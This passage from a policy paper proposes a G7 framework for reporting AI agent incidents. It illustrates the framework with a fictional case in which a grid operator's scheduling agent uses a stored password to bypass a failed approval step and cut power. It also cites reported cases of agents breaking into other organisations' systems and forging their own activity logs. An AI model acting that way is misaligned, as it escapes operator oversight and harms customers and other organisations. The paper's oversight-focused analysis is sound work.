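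A report should then distinguish what the operator told the agent to do from what the agent was technically able to do. Nordtal had told its agent not to switch anything without approval, but had left a password where the agent could read it. Under the draft definition, breaking a limit can make an event reportable even if it causes no harm, so officials need to know what the limit was. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to state the scope and restrictions of a task in the agent's instructions. An operator that follows this advice can copy the relevant lines into its report.

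The questions about tools should also cover accounts. Ezell and colleagues suggest recording how the agent gained access to each tool, for example with the user's credentials, with the developer's, or by creating its own account. At Nordtal, the answer is that the agent took a password nobody had given it. Broad access can also cause harm when a user grants it deliberately. Ezell and colleagues cite an agent that had remote access to its user's computer and made unintended changes, after which the computer was unusable.

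A timeline of the agent's actions would show how the failure developed. Ezell and colleagues cite earlier research on two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A form with only broad categories could record both as the same kind of collision. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat. This written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so the report should keep it separate from the record of what the agent did.

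The timeline should also include any other agents involved. Nordtal would not know on the first evening that the bus company had an agent, so the form must accept "unknown" and allow a later correction. The bus company could send a separate report if it suspected a connection.

A question about oversight would establish which actions needed a person's approval and why the safeguard failed. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists "existing safeguards and policies" among the components of a report. It also notes that reports of near misses can reveal which conditions prevented harm. According to CyberScoop, the international security guidance of May 2026 recommends that a person approve high-impact actions and leaves the system's designers to decide which actions those are. Nordtal had such a rule, and a report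 containing only "human approval required" would make its controls look better than they were.

A report would state how the operator detected the event. Nordtal's monitoring raised an alarm about the line but not about the agent, and an engineer found the connection between them manually. If many operators reported similar experiences, governments would learn that agents were operating without effective monitoring.

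The form should also record whether the agent has stopped, how long stopping it took and what happened to the service afterwards. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, says that before deployment, every AI system needs a plan for containing it while experts look for the cause of an incident. Turning off a scheduling agent is safe only if enough staff can schedule power by hand. Before turning off its own copy of the agent, a French utility would want to know how Nordtal managed this.

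Some of these questions should have fixed answers, and others need free text. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish analysis of a single incident, which reconstructs what happened and why, from analysis across many incidents, which looks for patterns. Free text helps investigators reconstruct a single incident, while fixed answers make reports much easier to count and compare. Both kinds of analysis are still at an early stage for AI, so governments should expect to revise the form.

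### Tracing an action to an agent

The attribution problem is that a victim usually sees an action on its own system and has to trace it to an account, an agent, an operator and a developer. Nordtal's switching system recorded the command under a maintenance account, so it looked like the work of an employee or an intruder. The engineer could link the command to the agent only because Nordtal owned both systems.

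An agent is harder to trace when another company runs it. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack on it from beginning to end. OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. Until then, the public knew that an AI agent was responsible but not who was running it. A victim's report must therefore be valid even if it names no agent, operator or developer.

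Giving each agent its own identity would make tracing easier. *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny* (Robinson, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool, now in preview, that does this for agents such as Claude Code. It lets a company's records show which agent requested access, where they might otherwise show only the employee who runs it. In submissions to NIST, a large group of companies and other organisations asked for unique, verifiable credentials that an operator can revoke at machine speed. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) summarises their shared view that NIST's existing identity standard is a foundation but incomplete for agents.

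A digital identity helps only when the agent uses it. Nordtal's agent could have had one and still logged in with the maintenance password. The May guidance also recommends credentials that expire quickly, which might have helped more in this case. An identity issued by one company is also of little use to another company that cannot verify it.

A report should include the raw evidence, such as accounts, network addresses and exact times, and state how confident the reporter is about each link. Nordtal could be certain which agent acted and that Nordtal was its operator, but on the first evening it might not know which model Ferrand was using. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations that train or test agents to open channels for reports from affected outsiders. A victim could use one to ask whether a developer's records match its own.

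### Keeping the records

Attribution fails if the records no longer exist. The sign-in and audit logs in Microsoft's preview expire after seven to 30 days unless the customer sends them elsewhere. Logs kept for that long could have expired before OpenAI looked for the Medicare break-in, and would certainly have expired before Services Australia heard of it.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. In a memorandum on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and AI systems did. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) explains that the memorandum creates no new duty to keep records. It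 could still influence companies that fear a criminal investigation. NIST lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users among its future work.

Each organisation would have to keep its own part of the evidence:

- The model's developer would keep a history of model versions and, where it runs the model for customers, the inputs and outputs.
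- The firm that built the agent would keep the scaffolding's logs and a record of every change to it.
- The operator would keep the agent's instructions, permissions and approvals, and each tool's record of what the agent did.
- The owner of any system that the agent reached would keep its access logs.

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the model's developer does not store their prompts and outputs. A hospital might choose one to protect patients, and may then hold the only copy of these records, as may an operator that runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The American memorandum asks prosecutors to examine whether choosing zero retention was reasonable given the risks.

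Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary, with longer periods for agents in riskier settings. They don't specify a length, but they note that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days by default and for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies. For critical sectors, six months would have covered the longest delay among the dated cases of 2026, which was the four to five months between the first visa applications and their publication. A year would leave some margin for incidents that take longer to find.

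Keeping an agent's logs for longer increases security risks as well as storage costs, because thieves could steal patients' details or a map of a power grid from them. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk to patients but does little to protect the grid. A compromise would be to keep compact records of logins, approvals and actions for a year and full logs for a shorter time. After any first notice of an incident, all the organisations involved would have to stop deleting records and logs.

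The records also have to be stored where the agent can't tamper with them, since some of OpenAI's agents forged parts of their own activity records in July. Hoefer notes that the US guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs. The same guidance recommends running agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, so the logs should be copied elsewhere before the operator shuts it down. In-Q-Tel's guidebook also gives instructions for keeping a chain of custody, a record of who has handled each piece of evidence.

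### Reporting in stages

A rule requiring a complete account would delay every report, much as OpenAI's wish for completeness caused a delay in Australia. Finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, according to In-Q-Tel's guidebook, and Dixon and Frase accept that some data will not be apparent when a company first reports.

Reports should come in stages, with different information due at each one. The G7 could adopt the schedule of the EU's NIS2 directive, which European utilities already have to follow for significant incidents. The deadlines would run from the time the operator or developer reasonably suspected that an agent was involved.

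In a **first notice**, due within 24 hours, the reporter would identify itself and state what happened and when, which service was affected, which agent was involved if known, whether that agent is still running, and what other users should check immediately. The reporter would also state whether an intruder or an agent has already gained access to a system. A yes on that last point might have saved Services Australia the days it spent testing whether the Medicare flaw was real.

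An **update**, due within 72 hours, would correct the first notice. It would also list the exact versions, permissions, tools and accounts, any stolen credentials, and the affected organisations that the reporter has told. Nordtal could use its update to correct the number of customers and to rule out an intruder.

A **final report**, about a month later, would contain the full timeline, the causes, the failures of oversight, the role of other agents, and the repairs. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, asks for a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". That qualification is sensible. A company still investigating after a month should send a progress report.

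Asking for too much in the first notice delays it. The engineers who know the answers are busy restoring the service. Nordtal would have to wait for Ferrand to supply the version number, and Ferrand might have to wait for the model's developer. Lawyers would want to check any statement about causes, because a court could later treat it as an admission. A compulsory question about the cause also encourages people to guess, and a wrong guess can send other operators looking for the wrong fault. A good test for each question is whether the answer would change what the recipient does that night.

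Some short notices will turn out to be wrong, and a mistaken notice that names Ferrand's product could harm the firm. Every first notice should therefore be marked as provisional and be easy to withdraw.

Nordtal's first notice and final report might contain the following.

| Field | First notice, 3 March, 22:00 | Final report, 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Nordtal, grid operator, Germany; duty manager's telephone number | Nordtal, with evidence from Ferrand |
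| Event | Agent apparently switched load without approval; local power cut | Agent moved 12 megawatts between substations without approval; a line overloaded |
| Times | Power lost 17:42, restored 18:20; agent suspected 19:10 | Approval failed 17:31; login 17:38; switching 17:40; then as before |
| Effect | About 9,000 customers; no known injuries | 11,000 customers for 38 minutes; no injuries |
| Agent and model | Ferrand's scheduling agent; versions unknown | Agent version 4.2, updated 24 February; exact model version |
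| Access already gained? | Yes, to the switching system | Yes, for four minutes |
| Intruder? | Possible | No evidence of one |
| Agent stopped? | Yes; staff are scheduling by hand | Restarted 24 March with no connection to the switching system |
| Instructions and permissions | Left for the update | Could propose changes but not carry them out |
| Tools and accounts | Left for the update | Agent read a maintenance password in a configuration file |
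| Other agents | Left for the final report | Bus company's charging agent added demand |
| Oversight and detection | Left for the final report | Approval tool failed; no alarm covered the agent's logins |
| Causes | Left for the final report | Scaffolding that sought another method after errors; exposed password; outdated network plan; agent bypassed approval |
| Advice to other users | Check whether the agent can reach switching accounts | Install version 4.3, which stops when approval fails; remove stored passwords |

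The first notice is wrong about the number of customers and the possible intruder, but neither error makes its advice less useful. A utility in France could check its own agent's access that night, four weeks before the final report explained the cause.

### What could cross a border

The German authorities would need most of this information to investigate, but other governments would need only enough to recognise the same danger at home. Perset and colleagues want countries to share knowledge about incidents without overriding laws on privacy, intellectual property or security. The information in Nordtal's report could be divided like this.

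| Field | Could go to other G7 governments | Would stay in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Sector, country and a reference number | Nordtal's name, unless it agrees; staff names and telephone numbers |
| Event, times and effect | Type of failure, timeline, number of customers, duration | Names of substations and the network plan |
| Agent and model | Product, versions, developer | Ferrand's source code |
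| Instructions and permissions | A summary of the limits that the agent broke | Full text of the instructions |
| Tools and accounts | That the agent found and used a stored password | Account name, file location and network addresses |
| Other agents | That a charging agent added demand | The bus company's name, unless it agrees |
| Oversight, detection and stopping | How the safeguards failed and how staff stopped the agent | Details of monitoring that an attacker could evade |
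| Causes and advice | All of the findings and repairs | Full logs and the model's written reasoning |

Ferrand might object most strongly to sharing its product's name, since a French rival could exploit the news. But without the name, a utility in Lyon would learn only that a scheduling agent had misbehaved somewhere, and could not tell whether its own was at risk. The report sent abroad should therefore include the product and version even if Ferrand objects. It can usually omit Nordtal's name, which adds little to the warning.

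Keeping the logs in Germany would prevent foreign experts from checking the German account of the cause. Ezell and colleagues note that no dedicated, secure infrastructure exists for sharing such detailed incident data. They suggest giving investigators access to an AI system on the developer's premises. Germany could similarly invite British or American specialists to examine the logs at Nordtal.

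The general description of the weakness is also risky to share before Ferrand has repaired it. If it leaked, attackers would learn that these agents could reach stored passwords, but not where to find one. Withholding the description would leave other utilities exposed to the same accident. Sharing seems better in this case because operators can remove the passwords without waiting for Ferrand.

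## How reports would pass between governments

By 22:00 on the day of the power cut, the German authorities have Nordtal's first notice. A utility in France that runs the same Ferrand agent needs the warning that night. The notice has to go through two national contact points, the offices that receive domestic reports and exchange them with other governments. These offices could send reports directly to one another, send them through a central hub, or store their own reports in a common format and answer each other's queries.

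### Direct exchange

In a direct exchange, the notice would travel in four steps:

1. The German duty officer removes Nordtal's name, the names of the substations and anything else that should stay in Germany.
2. The officer sends the remaining summary to seven other contact points, one for each of the other six states and one for the EU.
3. Each recipient checks whether operators in its own country use Ferrand's agent and decides whom to warn. The French office also calls Ferrand.
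4. Questions come back to Germany, and the German office later sends the update and the final report to the same seven addresses.

No other route is faster, and the cost is low because the offices could begin with secure email and a telephone rota. Governments can also start in pairs. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) announced one such arrangement on 13 October.

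With separate arrangements, however, eight participants would form 28 pairs, each of which could have its own confidentiality rules. Germany might tell France the name of the product but send the United States only a vague summary, and US officials would not know what had been left out. Eight offices would also hold similar sets of reports, and none would be responsible for comparing them.

Direct exchange works only if every member has one known contact point, and it is not obvious which agency that would be in the United States. NIST, NSA and CISA jointly run a voluntary channel for AI incidents, while the White House task force is designing its own process. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, which protects American infrastructure, has no visible part in the task force. A German officer who contacted the wrong agency at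 night could lose a day or more, as happened with OpenAI's email to Services Australia.

### A central hub

With a central hub, the German office would send its summary to one place. Staff there would check it, translate it and compare it with earlier reports. Suppose a Canadian water company had reported in February that its agent had found a way around a failed approval step. The hub's staff could notice that Ferrand had built both agents and send a combined notice to every country where operators use its products.

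*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a similar body for researchers who find flaws in AI models, a Disclosure Coordination Center that would route standard flaw reports to everyone affected. At present, researchers may not report a flaw, or may tell only one developer even when other companies' models share it. Governments could make the same mistake. Germany would think of warning France, because Ferrand is French, but might not know that a railway in Japan uses the same scaffolding.

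A hub would need staff at all hours, translators, secure computers and a legal home, none of which the G7 has. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed a new body with his international counterparts. If governments created such a body, it could run a hub.

The hub would also hold descriptions of weaknesses in power grids and hospitals across eight jurisdictions, so a single break-in could expose them all. If its staff cleaned up each report before passing it on, they would repeat OpenAI's mistake in Australia. They should forward first notices immediately, marked as provisional, and check them afterwards.

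### A federated system

In a federated system, Nordtal's full report would stay in a German database. All members would use the same form and codes for events such as a failed approval step, so the same query would work in every database. On 4 March a French official could ask whether, since January, any agent had used a stored password after an approval tool failed. The German database would return one match and a reference number. The French official would then request details, and the German office would decide how much to release.

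The logs stay in Germany unless Germany agrees to share them. But a system that only responds to queries cannot warn anyone who has not thought to ask, so the French utility would still be at risk at midnight. Standing queries, which are saved searches that run whenever a new report arrives, would reduce this problem. France could ask in advance for every incident that involves Ferrand's products.

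Queries can also reveal secrets. Even if nobody released Nordtal's name, an official could identify it by asking first about German grid operators, then about one region, and then about the evening of 3 March. The databases would have to log queries and refuse very narrow ones.

Dixon and Frase (2024) use "federated" differently in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, an earlier paper for CSET, the Georgetown centre. They mean a framework in which a single authority sets minimum requirements and other bodies adapt them, wherever the data are stored. Their evidence therefore supports the common form more than it supports keeping reports in their home countries. They found that reporting in American healthcare, which lacked such a framework, was fragmented, and that voluntary schemes missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. No authority can impose minimum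 requirements on the G7, so the members would have to agree on them and then enact them separately.

Dixon and Frase also argue for combining three kinds of report, because each misses incidents when used alone. Mandatory reports come from organisations with a legal duty to report. Voluntary reports come from people and groups who choose to use an official channel. Citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdogs. In the fictional power cut, Nordtal would have to report, the bus company might volunteer that its charging agent had been active, and a local journalist might be the first to connect the two. Contact points should accept all three kinds and label them, since a duty manager's notice usually deserves more trust than an anonymous tip.

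A common form has to suit the offices that will use it, and many contact points would probably be cyber security agencies. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, are considering building on the OECD's reporting framework. It warns that the framework includes too little cyber security information for the security community to adopt it widely. The additional questions about accounts, permissions and intruders would supply some of that information.

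### Comparing the designs

| Design | Speed | Confidentiality | Cost | If one member withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | Minutes to hours | Eight offices hold a summary; the sender chooses what each receives | Low to start; grows with every new member | Others may not notice, especially if the member tells only some of them |
| Central hub | Hours, or days if staff check reports first | One store of sensitive reports, attractive to thieves | High, but shared | Staff can notice a long silence and tell the others |
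| Federated system | Fast for answers; no warning without a standing query | Full reports stay at home | Eight compatible databases and their staff | An empty answer looks the same as "no incidents" |

A combination looks best for early warning. Each contact point would send first notices directly to all the others at the same time, and keep full reports in its own country, in the common format, for later queries. The French utility would hear about the stored password that night, and French specialists could ask about causes the following week. A few analysts would still have to compare the notices, but they could work from the summaries without a central copy of every log.

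No design can force a government to share reports, but members could agree to publish how many reportable incidents they withheld each quarter, with a general reason such as "classified" or "under criminal investigation". A government could lie about the number, but officials may be more reluctant to sign a false statement than to leave an answer blank.

### Trade secrets and unrepaired weaknesses

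Ferrand has reason to worry about the notice because it describes both how the company's product works and a weakness that Ferrand has not repaired.

Security agencies deal with the first worry by marking documents to show how far recipients may pass them on. The most common scheme is the Traffic Light Protocol:

- **Red:** only the people who receive the document directly may have it.
- **Amber:** recipients may share it within their organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves. A stricter version excludes the clients.
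- **Green:** recipients may share it within their professional community, but not publicly.
- **Clear:** anyone may have it. NIST, NSA and CISA gave their October guidance this marking.

Germany could mark the first notice amber, which would let the French contact point warn utilities that use Ferrand's agent without posting the warning online. But the marking relies only on a promise to restrict sharing. Australia tabled its messages about the Medicare break-in in parliament within months, and companies may fear that a foreign parliament or court could also make their reports public.

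The usual answer to the second worry is delayed release, where recipients withhold a technical description until the developer has fixed the weakness. The delay needs a final date, or a slow developer could keep everyone else uninformed. It should also cover only details that help an attacker more than a defender, which would exempt the warning about stored passwords. In the Medicare case, other governments could have learned in August that an agent under test had broken into a health statistics service, while the name of the service and the method stayed secret until Services Australia had fixed the weakness.

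### Classified material and government-only channels

Some reports will begin with an intelligence agency, for example one that discovers a hostile state hijacking a utility's AI agents. The agency may classify the report to protect its source. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada share intelligence with Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance. The other G7 members, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, are not part of it. A classified warning might therefore reach Australia before France, even though only France is in the G7.

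Agencies often get around classification limits by writing a report in two parts, separated by a "tear line". The secret details go above the line. The text below it lists what operators should check without giving any clue to the source, so agencies can send it through ordinary channels. Speed also helps, because once a company's own unclassified notice has reached the other contact points, classifying the investigation later cannot undo the warning.

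*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a system in which developers report to one government agency. Ortega, of Apollo Research, compares advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, because the worst events in each could kill thousands of people within months. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The developer would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering it, for instance through a phone line staffed day and night.

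Ortega illustrates the regime with an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid:

1. Six hours after discovering the emails, the developer calls the agency and passes on what it knows about the attacker.
2. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not yet succeeded and gives the attacker's network addresses to the police.
3. Twenty days after the first call, the agency starts to investigate the cause. It has access to the model and to the full record of the attacker's requests, and finds a new way of getting past the model's safety filter.
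4. The agency orders developers to test their models against the new method before release.

There is a good case for keeping some information between companies and governments. An attacker's addresses and a working method of evading a safety filter would be dangerous to share in a forum with a hundred members, and only a government can order a developer's competitors to fix the same weakness. American precedents also support the short reporting deadline. Ortega notes that nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity.

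The regime covers only models that the public can use, so it would have missed nearly all the known agent incidents of 2026, which happened during training or testing. Ortega also concedes that developers would have a reason to make as few claims as possible to reduce the number of reportable incidents, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal does not discuss other countries, and an agency with a national security mission might be the least willing to tell foreign governments what it had learned.

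A government-only channel would suit reports of attacks by hostile states and of methods for defeating safeguards. Reports of Nordtal's password problem should go through the ordinary channel, because utilities need to know about the problem to act on it.

### What a regulator may pass abroad

A regulator normally collects company secrets under a law that limits what it may do with them. California's SB 53 has no provision for sharing them abroad. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement with those regulators that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

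The members could sign one such arrangement together, instead of 28 separate ones. They could also use the reporting form to ask the company for consent to share the summary abroad. Many companies would probably agree if the form listed exactly which fields would leave the country.

The choice of contact point also affects how candid companies are. In their nine case studies of safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting systems run by regulators and those run by agencies without regulatory powers. A company has less to fear from an office that cannot fine it, but such an office may have no power to demand missing facts. It would make sense for the regulator to receive compulsory reports and pass the summaries to a separate contact point, which would also accept voluntary reports.

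The Frontier Model Forum's worry that voluntary remarks could trigger reporting duties also applies across borders. If an American developer informally told British testers about a fault and the news reached Brussels through the G7, the company might be asked why it had not reported the fault there, and other developers might stop talking to the testers. But if the company knew that its model was involved in a serious incident, it was already required to notify Brussels, and the exchange would only have revealed that it had not done so.

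### When a candid report becomes evidence

In its final report, Nordtal admits that it left a maintenance password where an agent could read it. A factory that lost a night's production could quote that admission in court. Without legal protection, Nordtal's lawyers would try to make the report vaguer.

The usual remedy is a safe harbour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI would start with a pilot. A safe harbour can offer at least three kinds of protection:

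- **Relief from penalties.** The regulator reduces or waives a fine for a failure that the company reported promptly. The American offer of regulatory flexibility belongs here.
- **Protection from lawsuits.** Victims cannot claim damages for the incident, or can claim only limited amounts.
- **Evidential privilege.** Nobody can use the report itself in court, but victims can still prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses.

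The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can shield negligence. If Nordtal's engineers had warned managers about the password a year earlier, protection from lawsuits would leave the factory to pay for a loss that Nordtal could have prevented. It would also weaken the incentive to prevent the next failure, and prevention matters more in a hospital than in most businesses. A company might even report quickly to gain immunity.

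Evidential privilege largely avoids this objection, because victims keep the right to sue and gather evidence. CIRCIA, the American law on incidents at infrastructure operators, takes this approach. It keeps reports to CISA, and documents written solely to prepare them, out of court, but does not protect a company's other records. A G7 scheme could combine privilege with some relief from penalties, and deny both to companies that report late, conceal facts or were reckless. GovAI's preference for a pilot is sensible, since nobody has yet measured how much more AI companies would disclose in return for these protections.

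*Responsible Reporting* also suggests a financial incentive for developers to report incidents. Those who joined a voluntary scheme would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith. This would avoid granting them immunity, but a deposit large enough to influence OpenAI or Google would exclude a small firm such as Ferrand.

All of these protections are harder to provide across borders, because a German privilege does not bind a court in California and a promise by G7 leaders binds no court at all. Until each member had changed its law, the contact points could protect companies only by limiting what they sent. That would help Nordtal but not Ferrand, because the summary has to identify Ferrand's product.

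### Why the United States would share

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the United States would supply much of the data on developers. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere and Japan has Sakana AI, but these companies would probably produce far fewer reports than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

When a government shares a report, most of the benefit goes to the recipients, while the sender's own companies face embarrassment, leaks and perhaps lawsuits. Each government would therefore do best by withholding its own reports while the others shared theirs. The United States would have even more reason to withhold reports, because the European Commission can fine developers and might use an American report to begin an investigation.

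The United States would still gain a good deal. By Stein's figures, only about half of agents' tool use is in the United States, so a fault in an American agent could easily appear first in a foreign hospital or bank. Operators in Europe already have to report serious disruptions, whereas reporting duties under CIRCIA still depend on a final rule. An early report from Nordtal could protect an American utility that uses Ferrand's agent, and a report about an American agent could let its developer fix a fault before it reached more customers.

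In return, the other members could offer their operators' reports, the findings of Britain's testers and information that the EU can compel developers to provide. Japan would also have officials at work when it is night in Europe and North America.

The United States also has a weaker bargaining position than its share of developers suggests, because American companies that sell models in Europe have duties to the AI Office whatever the White House decides. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, even though the attacker and the victim were both American companies. If the United States withheld its reports, the other members would still get some information, but less of it and later.

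Retaliation would be a poor way to enforce sharing. If France stopped warning American hospitals about a faulty agent, France would gain nothing and patients would suffer. A better rule would judge members by whether they reported every incident that met the common definition and answered queries within an agreed time, regardless of how many incidents they had. The Commission could also promise not to fine a company solely on the basis of another member's report, while keeping its right to gather its own evidence.

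It is uncertain whether the United States wants such a bargain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) treats incident reporting as urgent. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but the United States was not among the governments that had signed it on 9 November.

### The industry route

Companies have proposed their own exchange. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would collect reports of incidents involving AI agents and warn the organisations affected. The alliance was then one week old and had more than 120 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. BlackRock, Capital One and Visa had also joined, but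 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not.

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report, such as an AI system accessing or exploiting someone else's system without authorisation, breaching confidential information, or continuing to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report certain near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a developer would have to report an event even if its agent believed it was in a simulation.

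SAFE's deadlines give different audiences different waiting times:

- Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible.
- They would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- They would send a confidential report to SAFE within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it.
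- They would report on repairs within 90 days.

If OpenAI had been a member and the reporting periods had started on 12 August, when its security team documented the Medicare break-in, SAFE would have received a confidential report by 18 August. Services Australia should have heard earlier, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email arrived.

SAFE would be less useful for the power cut. Nordtal's agent misused a password on its operator's system. It did not break into another company's computers or expose confidential data, so the event probably falls outside SAFE's main categories. The draft concentrates on security breaches and could miss an agent that disrupts a hospital or grid using its operator's own accounts. Four business days would also be too long for other users of the same agent to wait.

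Governments should copy the draft's strengths. Members would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials. A vice-president of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's harness, the software through which it acts, could serve as its flight recorder. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says SAFE might publish reusable tests and detection rules as well as advice. A utility could run such a test on its own agent immediately, which is more useful than reading about Nordtal's agent.

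The draft's weak point is that SAFE has no formal legal safe harbour. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a TinyFish company newsletter, points out that a plaintiff could demand the records that members preserve. An industry group cannot fix this, because only governments can grant privilege or reduce penalties.

Governments could join the proposed SAFE exchange as "non-controlling observers", learning from its findings without directing its work. Officials would not necessarily see the names or details behind those findings, and the draft leaves companies' existing legal duties in place. SAFE could therefore supplement compulsory reports but not replace them. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents SAFE as a request for comments, so governments cannot yet rely on it.

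The leading developers have other arrangements. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that details of its use were unclear. In September 2026 OpenAI also published its own framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Amazon and Microsoft take part in both the Forum and the alliance, but the companies whose agents caused most of the year's known incidents were outside SAFE when it was proposed. The G7 could persuade both groups to accept its common form, so that a company would have to describe an incident only once.

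### Victims outside the G7

A members-only mechanism would have left Australia out, so contact points should notify a victim's government even if it is not a member. If a contact point learned that an agent had entered a system in another country, it would have 24 hours to tell that country's cyber security agency, with enough detail to find and close the security gap.

This duty should not replace direct notice from the developer to the victim. Guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA lists coordinating with affected parties before notifying government, but it is voluntary. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

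Sharing warnings about other countries' incidents is riskier, because each new recipient increases the chance of a leak. Non-members could receive them if they adopted the common form, accepted the confidentiality rules and sent reports of their own. Australia could meet those conditions easily, since its cyber agency already works closely with three G7 members. The G7 may already have a way to admit such countries. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported in June that the leaders had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, though not specifically for incident reports.

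In the Medicare case, if OpenAI had told an American contact point within a day of 12 August and that office had forwarded the notice a day later, the Australian Signals Directorate would have known 32 days sooner.

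## From reports to a shared picture and a warning

Once Nordtal's first notice reaches all eight contact points, someone has to work out what it means for grids in other countries. Chan and colleagues want reports to give governments situational awareness. Mica Endsley, an American engineer who studied how pilots make decisions, divided situational awareness into three levels: perceiving events, understanding them and projecting what comes next.

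| Level | What reports supply | What analysts must add |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | What failed, when, where and in which agent | One record for each event, and an estimate of how much nobody has reported |
| Understanding | Versions, permissions, tools and suspected causes | Links to similar cases, and the rate of failure for a given amount of use |
| Projecting | Whether the agent is still running, and advice to other users | Where else the agent runs, and how quickly the failure could spread |

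Reports help least with projection, because each one describes a single organisation's past. Nordtal knows what its own agent did, but not which other utilities bought the same product. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* records the views of 36 experts who met in London in December 2025. They observed that investigators often cannot find out which system was involved in an incident or where else it might be running. They proposed a public register of AI systems in high-stakes uses. For power grids and hospitals, a confidential national register would be safer, because attackers could use a public one to find utilities that run a faulty agent.

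### Duplicates and links

The power cut at Nordtal could produce five reports, one each from Nordtal, Ferrand, the American developer of the model, the bus company and a local journalist. An official who counted reports would see five incidents. Analysts would have to match the reports by time, place and agent, and give the event one reference number. They could also wrongly merge two separate failures that look alike, which would hide a pattern. They should keep the original reports so that a colleague can undo a wrong match.

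Linking is harder because related cases may look quite different. The Canadian water company in the earlier example ran a different Ferrand product in a different sector. Its report would match Nordtal's only if both reports recorded the scaffolding and described a failed approval step.

The independent AI Incident Database links public cases by the company or type of system involved. Its *AI agent systems* page lists the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare break-in and a case in which an OpenAI research agent reportedly compromised an internal chip-design server. The list is useful to researchers, but the category is too broad for a utility to work out whether its own agent is at risk. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases lack the logs and technical details needed to link cases more precisely. Confidential reports could supply that information.

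### What the OECD's monitor shows

The OECD already builds a public picture of AI failures from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and passes on those that concern AI.
2. Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, using the OECD's definitions.
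3. Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles, and adds details such as the country, industry and type of harm.
4. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

About 1,000 AI events go through this process each day. The OECD gives two different figures for how many incidents and hazards the process identifies daily, around 10 and 30. It does not independently verify the news reports.

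The monitor is quick once an event is public, processing events that are one to four days old. It had an entry on the Hugging Face attack by 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, and another naming OpenAI on 21 July, the day the company admitted responsibility. The monitor also covers far more kinds of harm than any reporting law. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, health and child safety, and tracks which are gaining or losing coverage.

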